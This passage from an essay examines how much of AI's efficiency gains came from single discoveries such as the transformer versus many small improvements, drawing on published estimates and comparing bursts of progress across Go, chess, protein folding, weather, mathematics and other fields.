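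But money doesn't explain the start of the burst very well. ULMFiT improved on the best systems with a three-layer LSTM and about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and anyone could fine-tune BERT for a new task in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips. The timing suggests the discoveries helped attract the money, since companies had little reason to train enormous language models while labelled examples were scarce and larger LSTMs gave mixed results. Epoch AI leaves open whether the models grew because people realised that larger models performed better, because transformers made better use of size, or for some other reason. The first two explanations are hard to separate because much of the evidence that larger models performed better came from transformers, namely GPT, BERT and their successors.

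## How few discoveries account for the gains in language models

Attention, the transformer, pretraining and extra spending all helped language models, but test scores alone can't show how much each contributed. Researchers compare such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs a quarter of that, the new method's gain is 4.

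For language models, performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the right word. A model that gives the right word a 1 in 200 chance every time has a loss of 5.3. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, which most studies put between 1.7 and 2.

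### Estimates from published results

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the required compute has fallen, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their formula is:

loss = A ÷ (effective model size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

The effective figures equal the real ones in a starting year, then grow by a constant percentage each year to represent better methods. The version the researchers preferred implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They pooled ten versions and extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold, though their data don't directly show a gain that large.

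The transformer's estimated gain is a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. On these figures, the transformer mattered a lot, but most of the progress came from elsewhere, roughly as Hanson would expect.

Like Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for vision, this one assumes steady progress, so it can't reveal a burst by itself. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, but only slightly faster after the other dates they tried. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a speedup. The formula also makes the transformer's advantage nearly the same at every scale, 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows with compute, the formula counts that growth as general progress. Versions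 with changing exponents fitted the data almost as well, so the data can't show which version is right.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out another problem with the formula, which assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. Some labs are ahead, and a lab decides how much data to use partly based on how good its methods are. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes to data some gains that came from methods, and so underestimates progress. If those labs use less data because they are already ahead, it overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year, and the formula gave estimates of 16.5% in the first and 93% in the second.

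Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but estimates of the exponent for data offer a hint. The exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. In a first-pass calculation based on this gap, Whitfill estimates that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress ninefold. Correcting for all of that would leave a total gain of only about threefold over nine years, which is less than most estimates for the transformer alone, so the full correction is probably too big. Whitfill also says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

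In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating. The article keeps the central estimate of a threefold gain per year but gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, based on updated data.

### Taking a transformer apart

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments at MIT for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and later revised their results. They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

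| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each block of the network, not after | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Rotary codes for word position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer type of unit | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

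Papers that introduced an improvement generally reported a larger gain from it than later comparisons did. Adding up the gains reported in those papers will therefore tend to overestimate how much the small improvements contributed.

The small gains also don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need about 3.5 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They compare swapping one component at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so someone who tested each part this way would overrate them all.

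At this scale, their modern transformer had a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM. They then included estimates from other studies: about 2-fold for a design called mixture of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

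Gundlach and colleagues think that much of the missing gain comes from scale-dependent innovations, meaning methods whose compute-equivalent gain grows as more compute is used. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. In both cases, loss followed a curve of the form:

loss − 1.9 = A ÷ (compute)^α

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these exponents, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much compute to halve the distance between its loss and the floor, while a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much. The table shows what the two fitted curves imply.

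| Compute used to train the transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss (FLOP) | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |

Only the top row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. The others assume that both curves keep their shape.

The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model bigger. Under their rule, ten times the compute makes the model about five times bigger, while the data less than doubles. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The two rules work about equally well for models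 of modest size, but the newer rule's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the newer rule using the published formulas instead of running experiments. Their figure of 3.7 falls within Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to get a total for 2023. The gains multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms, which add.

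| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Changes whose gains don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 8.13 | 100% |

The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the top two changes together account for 88%. Ho and colleagues had attributed only 20% to the transformer. Much of the difference arises because Gundlach and colleagues credit the growth in the transformer's advantage to the transformer itself, while Ho and colleagues' formula spreads that growth over later years as if it came from new ideas.

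The split between the transformer and Chinchilla is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers followed Kaplan's rule for about two years, and much of Chinchilla's gain came from correcting it. Someone who compared an LSTM directly with a transformer whose size and training data were well balanced would credit the transformer with the whole 88%.

The 2023 compute figure is also modest. It comes from a trend line through many notable models, and GPT-3 had already used more than twenty times as much compute in 2020. If the curves hold at that scale, the transformer's share would be even larger in the largest models.

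### How one discovery can look like steady progress

Suppose nobody had improved the transformer after 2017, and developers had trained the same design with 3.5 times more compute each year. On the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over an LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, so it would have grown by roughly 63% a year. A researcher who used an LSTM as the reference would find methods improving at a smooth exponential rate, even though nobody had discovered anything new.

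Gundlach and colleagues make this point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which contain many smaller networks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each word. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses its whole network for every word. The series improves by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but the same models have a constant gain of 2 over a dense transformer, so their rate of improvement in that comparison is zero.

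One discovery and a growing budget can together produce a smooth curve of rising efficiency, which weakens the common argument that such a curve is evidence for many small discoveries. Gains that come mostly from one discovery can also arrive gradually, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to infer a burst of progress from them. Any estimate of how fast methods improved depends on the model they are compared with, and people can reasonably choose different ones.

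Part of the transformer's gain did arrive at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, estimates that part at about 91-fold for the compute used to train the first transformer. At Ho and colleagues' average rate, that equals about four and a half years of progress, less than half of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The improvement people saw in 2017 was smaller, because the estimate compares the transformer with a plain LSTM, and the translation systems it replaced were already better than that.

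Scale dependence also bears on what would happen if compute stopped growing. With the same earlier figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled every 7 months as budgets rose, but would have doubled only every 13 months or so with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress still comes from the switch to the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with a short formula:

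capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, capability eventually levels off at T², however many ideas researchers have.

The real world is probably less extreme. Researchers who expected more compute every year had good reason to look for methods that use it, and they might look for other kinds if compute ran short. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that progress would continue under a compute freeze because some improvements work at any scale. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the smaller model, adding layer normalisation, rotary codes and FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on graphics cards, gave a combined gain of 3.5.

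The combined gain was only 1.8 in the larger model, so even these improvements may shrink as models grow. Two methods that Sanderson and colleagues expected to help only in large models made the smaller one worse, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, and made roughly no difference in the larger one. These numbers are rough because the runs lasted only 50,000 training steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary codes. They disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about how much progress is possible without more compute, but agree about which kind of innovation has helped most.

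### How far to trust the 72%

The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is the extrapolation. Their largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The wider range is less informative because changing the exponent alone also changes the predictions at scales where they had measurements. The abstract of the revised paper gives a different total, 6,930.

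The ranking of the discoveries changes less across these variations than the total gain does. In all of them, the transformer and the better balance of model size and data still account for most of the gain.

Larger experiments would help more than further analysis of old results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated efficiency gains by comparing models across many benchmarks, but it had too few starting models at different levels of compute to test whether the gains depend on scale.

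Another weakness is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared dense transformers with a redesigned LSTM in 672 training runs. The redesigned network reached a lower loss for the same compute from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The team includes one of the LSTM's inventors, who has an interest in this result, but the tested range extends well beyond the point to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

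The 352 figure therefore compares the transformer with the plain LSTM of 2012, not with the best recurrent network anyone could have built. The newer recurrent design can process a whole passage in parallel during training, which the LSTM couldn't. It also copies the transformer's pattern of alternating two kinds of layer, so it isn't clear that anyone would have found it without the transformer.

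Forethought gives another reason to think that the discovery of the transformer didn't depend on a rare insight. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers would almost certainly notice that. If so, the transformer could account for most of the measured gain even though researchers would have found it within a few years as compute budgets grew. That would fit the view that compute sets the pace of progress.

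Mixture of experts may also have contributed more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They used a constant twofold gain in compute efficiency over a dense transformer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the gain grows with compute, exceeding sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. One of their models used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each word and matched a dense model of 6.1 billion weights with about a seventh of the compute. If Tian and colleagues are right, progress measured against a dense transformer has been slower than progress measured against an LSTM, but not zero, and there are at least three important scale-dependent innovations.

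### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and Ho and colleagues' method can't separate better data from better algorithms. This omission could be serious. Ho observes that the algorithms behind GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, don't look very different. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, his best guess when later stages of training are included, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. He finds it hard to see how the differences in design could explain a gain that large.

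Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of model-building recipes and training text separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections start with web pages that Reddit users had linked to and end with a much larger set that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

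With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the period, or 1.51 times a year, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24 times a year. Using the newest data and recipe together gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57 times a year, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the improvements overlap, so multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect.

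This result covers only gains made after the transformer, since every recipe in the comparison was already a transformer. It therefore doesn't contradict the large share of the gains attributed to the transformer itself. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes also fits Byrnes's estimate that the core algorithm has brought a less than tenfold gain since 2018.

Data quality may matter less in bigger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs better text because it can store less of what it learns, while a large one can train on a lot of poor text without harm. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found this pattern when they trained models on a small sample of the web, with and without five common filters. The smallest models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on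 it for long enough. Some of the larger models even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order.

But Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion words and word pieces, training on unfiltered data might start to give better results than training on filtered data at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 50,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, so filtering probably still helps the largest models, though perhaps by less than a factor of 12.

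Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of it went into keeping training stable on very large clusters and fitting bigger models into memory. Developers couldn't have used so much compute without it, but a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit. The results also depend on their choice of benchmarks. One newer dataset, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 data, probably because it contains a lot of computer code, patents and scientific papers, which help little with multiple-choice questions about everyday English.

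Some of the apparent gain from data actually comes from compute. Developers now use large models to write training text for smaller ones, or train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the larger model's compute, so copying its abilities looks like a huge improvement. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the recent gains, but sees signs that changes to architecture and training algorithms have begun to matter more again.

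Counting better data could lower the transformer's share of the gain from 72% to 55%. This rough estimate multiplies Gundlach and colleagues' total without data, 3,360, by the full data gain of 12, which gives about 40,000. If the transformer's advantage is also at the low end of their narrower range, where the total without data is 485, its share falls to about 45%. The transformer is still the biggest single item in that case, but roughly 40% of the gain comes from better data and other small improvements.

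So Hanson's picture of many little innovations describes pretraining since 2019 fairly well, but it describes the whole period since 2012 poorly. Pretraining also accounts for a shrinking share of progress because, as Patel and Han point out, much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiments did not cover.

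## Whether other fields of AI show the same pattern

Vision and language are poor tests of a general claim about bursts, because people picked them as examples after the bursts happened. Games, speech, protein structure prediction, weather forecasting, driving, robotics, tabular data and mathematics make a wider sample, though several of these are also famous for a sudden success.

### Go

Computer Go improved fairly steadily before AlphaGo. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected tournament results and online ratings and found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap, where the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. At the end of 1997, the leading program won two of three games with an 11-stone head start against strong young Taiwanese players, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation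 of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

The candidate breakthrough in Go is combining deep networks with tree search, which AlphaGo used to beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The table measures strength in Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. The AlphaGo ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), and the approximate rating of Crazy Stone, a strong earlier program, comes from *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). GPUs are graphics cards, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

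| Program | Date | Elo rating | Hardware used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | ordinary processors |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

If a stone is worth about 100 Elo points, a common rule for amateurs, the first AlphaGo was roughly 12 years ahead of Crazy Stone at the old rate of progress, but it also used far more hardware. Just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a version of AlphaGo with a single graphics card had an Elo rating of only around 2,200, which reduces the lead to about three years. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, which fits Christiano's point that Go had been a neglected field. Rival programs were improving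 quickly too. Facebook's had gained two or three ranks within a few months by using neural networks.

AlphaGo's bigger jump came after its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. By January 2017 it had gained 1,119 Elo points while playing on a twelfth as many chips, so extra playing hardware can't explain the gain. At 100 points a stone and one stone a year, that is about 11 years of progress in ten months. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's design and found that each added around 600 points. One was ResNet's method of learning corrections, so an idea from the ImageNet contest may have accounted for about half of the largest jump in Go.

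The 11-year figure is rough. A stone is worth more Elo points among experts than among amateurs, and if a stone is worth 200 points, the jump shrinks to under six years. The figure also counts only the chips used for play and leaves out training, though the final AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Go clearly had a burst, but the size of any discontinuity depends on how stones are converted to Elo and whether training is counted.

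Even so, Hiroshi Yamashita came close to the right date in 2011 by simply extending the trend in Go programs. He predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress had slowed in the years just before AlphaGo, so part of the burst was a catch-up to the earlier trend. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had expected to wait another decade or so. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play.

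### Chess

Computer chess improved steadily rather than in a burst. According to Grace, the best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with roughly half of that coming from faster hardware. By the time of Deep Blue's famous win over Kasparov in 1997, this gradual improvement had brought programs past the best human player. Software kept improving afterwards. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that a modern version of Stockfish could play at Deep Blue's level on a PC from 1994.

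AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka overtook an older one at the top of a Swedish rating list. The list's organisers moved to faster computers at the same time, which explains part of the jump. But two other lists that had kept the same hardware also recorded a large jump.

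AlphaZero is the best candidate for a breakthrough in chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and trained it on games against itself, which they generated with 5,000 TPUs. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws.

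AlphaZero's 64% score in chess corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points, or two years of ordinary progress, though strong programs draw so often that the rating scale probably understates the difference. AlphaZero's most unusual feature was that one method worked for three games. AI Impacts questions whether that should count as a discontinuity, because it isn't clear that anyone had tried hard to do this before.

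Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their chess program in 2020, and chess programs in 2026 are far stronger than any person. Progress in computer chess was gradual over the whole period.

### Speech, proteins and weather

In speech recognition, the candidate breakthrough is using deep networks to identify sounds, and the usual measure of progress is the share of words a program gets wrong. Before deep networks, researchers relied heavily on adding more data. Grace cites two studies in which each doubling of the training data cut the error rate on news broadcasts by about the same number of percentage points. Another researcher extrapolated this trend to estimate that perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings (roughly 70 to 1,100 years of speech).

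Speech recognition had a burst of progress that began with a modest jump, much as machine translation did. In 2011, Microsoft researchers trained a deep network on 309 hours of telephone conversations and cut the error rate on a standard test from 23.6% to 16.1%. That was only one percentage point better than the record of 17.1%, but the older type of system that held the record had trained on about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much data. Microsoft then reduced the error rate by an average of about 17% a year, reaching 5.1% in 2017, about the level of professional transcribers.

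Protein structure prediction is the strongest candidate for a sudden jump. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein structures that have not yet been published. Scores run from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, the best median score was around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

How far ahead of the trend the second jump was depends on where the trend starts. Scores rose about 9 points a year between 2016 and 2018, and at that rate the next 28 points came about a year early. But scores had improved little in the decade before 2016, and at a rate of one point a year, the same gain would have come 26 years early. The second- and third-placed teams in 2018 scored about 52, which suggests that the whole field was already speeding up.

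AlphaFold 2 meets the definition of a breakthrough, because most of the leading teams in the 2022 contest built on it. It is less clearly a single discovery. Its developers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. One of these, attention, came from language processing.

Weather forecasts had been improving by about one day per decade, meaning that a five-day forecast became as accurate as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The gains came from better physics, better observations and faster computers. In 2022 and 2023, Huawei and Google DeepMind showed that neural networks trained on past weather could match or beat the leading physics-based model. Huawei's forecasts stayed accurate for about 10 to 15 hours longer than that model's on most measures, equal to four to six years of progress at the old rate.

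The reduction in computing needed was larger than the gain in accuracy. A neural network can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute on one chip, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based model in 2025. Weather forecasting has therefore had a burst of progress, although the jump in accuracy was too small to meet AI Impacts' threshold. The networks also depend on the older approach, because they learn from weather records that physics-based models helped to reconstruct.

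### Driving, robots and tables of data

Self-driving cars seemed to improve enormously between 2004 and 2005. In the American military's 2004 desert race, the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Getting from there to a public service took much longer. Google's project, later Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2026 people could hail driverless taxis in several American cities.

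One measure of progress in self-driving is how far a test car travels before a human has to take over. In Waymo's reports to California, this distance rose from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2020, doubling roughly every 13 months. Progress was fast, with no obvious break in the trend. The measure is rough because companies choose their own routes and have some freedom in what they report.

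Deep networks made cars much better at recognising what is around them, but to drive, a car must also predict what people will do and cope with rare events. A breakthrough in one part of a system may do little for the whole until the other parts improve too.

Robotics has no long-running test like ImageNet or CASP, so its reputation for gradual progress is based mostly on impressions. Researchers have recently begun to control robots with networks adapted from language models. As of 2026, robots still do a much smaller share of the work in ordinary homes than language models do in offices.

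Predicting an outcome from a table, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, is a clearer exception. For years after AlexNet, boosted trees, which combine hundreds of simple sets of yes-or-no questions, usually did best, even compared with deep networks. In 2025, researchers reported that TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Trees are still widely used in 2026, and it is too early to say whether TabPFN will cause a burst of progress. Even if it does, deep learning will have taken over a decade longer to succeed with tables than with photographs.

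### Mathematics

Mathematics is the newest and fastest case. In 28 months, AI went from a silver medal in a contest for school students to a proof of the field's most famous open problem.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard |
| November 2025 | The company Harmonic's system proves a version of Erdős problem 124 without human help |
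| May 2026 | OpenAI settles Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 706 results at once, and announces a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI each prove that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ |

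The early results were modest. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Paul Erdős's problems, said the solution to problem 124 was short and relatively easy, and might have been in the training data. The later results surprised almost everyone. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

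The pace is hard to express in years of earlier progress because each problem is either open or solved. If AI improves steadily and many problems are about equally hard, it will solve none of them for years and then many at around the same time. Publication dates make this progress look even more sudden. OpenAI's 706 results appeared on one day because the company chose to release them together.

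The breadth of the results suggests general improvement more than a single trick. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in the article, said the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with but hadn't managed to put together. He thought the proof of the full hypothesis was quite different.

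That proof took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Alpöge chose the general approach of combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other mathematicians have since cut the proof from 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, so the argument was much less complicated than its original length suggested.

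Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs about VP and VNP on the same day, so it's unlikely that either company depended on a recent secret. Both may still have used an older discovery, and the obvious candidate is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Mathematics suits that method especially well because a computer can check answers and proofs, and Yudkowsky expects the same approach to work on anything else that people can reliably test.

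The most plausible explanation is that reasoning models made rapid progress possible, and two years of general improvement took them from contest questions to the Riemann hypothesis. Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment to separate such effects for the transformer, but nobody has published one for reasoning models.

### Algorithms at large

Two surveys looked at algorithms more widely and reached rather different conclusions about lumpiness. Grace's covers six areas:

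- Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once
- chess and Go
- breaking large numbers into their prime factors
- physics simulations
- scheduling and other planning problems
- machine learning

She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. But the amount of improvement varied a lot. Programs for satisfiability problems got 5% to 15% faster a year on average, but the time needed for some problems hardly changed, while for others it fell to a tiny fraction of what it had been. Some versions of one planning program brought more than five times as much improvement as others.

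Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" came out in December 2013, a year after AlexNet. It reports that gains in machine learning accuracy were diminishing steeply, though some vision tasks were progressing faster, and that Go programs were improving steadily by one stone a year. Both descriptions soon went out of date, so decades of smooth progress in a field evidently don't guarantee that its progress will stay smooth.

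In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied a much larger sample, 113 families of algorithms drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is a group of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that problems once far out of reach became practical. Improvements were large but infrequent, averaging 1.44 per family after the first algorithm.

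The gains also depended on the size of the problem, as the transformer's advantage does on compute.

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The two surveys disagree partly because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson count an advance only if it changes how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger, so making an algorithm three times faster at every size doesn't count. Their method therefore leaves out many of the incremental improvements that Grace's speed tests and game ratings pick up, which makes progress look more uneven. They also include only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes neural networks. Their results show that large, rare advances are normal in one part of computer science,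 but they are weak evidence of how often such advances happen in AI.

### Which fields people remember

Grace's survey shows how selection can distort the record of progress. Its figure of 5% to 15% a year for satisfiability comes from competitions. Grace also reports times for problems that a researcher had picked to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement. Times for problems picked this way are almost no guide to the field's usual pace.

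People also choose whole fields as examples because those fields are known for bursts. Go, protein structure and image recognition are famous because of theirs, while few outsiders follow progress in a field like nurse scheduling. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* warns that its first example was noticed because it was surprising, so it can't show how common such cases are. The paper suggests working through existing lists of the branches of science and engineering.

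Tests have a similar problem, because researchers often create a benchmark when a field looks ready to advance and stop using it once systems do well, as they did with GLUE. The results then mostly cover the burst. Slow progress can also go unrecorded. The Ing Cup, a Go contest with prizes for beating strong young players, ended in 2000, so its results don't cover the years that led up to AlphaGo.

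A fair sample of AI fields would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as the topics at a large AI conference in 2005. For each field, researchers would choose a test and a scale before looking at how scores changed over time. They would need at least ten years of scores from before any supposed breakthrough, along with the compute, data and number of people behind each score. They would also have to keep fields with no progress and tests that researchers had abandoned.

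Bursts of progress in different fields of AI can come from the same discovery. Vision, speech, Go, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting all sped up after researchers applied deep networks to them, and ideas such as ResNet and attention spread from one field to another. These five bursts are good evidence that a single method can speed up many fields, but they are closer to one example of a rare breakthrough than to five.

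## How often other technologies jumped, and whether that applies to AI

AI's history contains few independent examples of breakthroughs, but older technologies offer more. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends (38 in its final statistics), such as the height of the tallest structure, the price of books and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once in at least one trend. Five more delivered between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier records were too sparse or erratic to make that remarkable.

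### How the study found its jumps

The researchers looked specifically for jumps, so jumps are probably more common in their sample than in technology generally. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound. The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They collected around ninety suggestions and pursued those they could find data for. According to AI Impacts, about fifty were still unexamined or unfinished at the end of 2019.

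AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten large events. The researchers compared seven with a straight line through earlier records and the other three with an exponential curve. The last column of the table uses an exponential curve for all ten.

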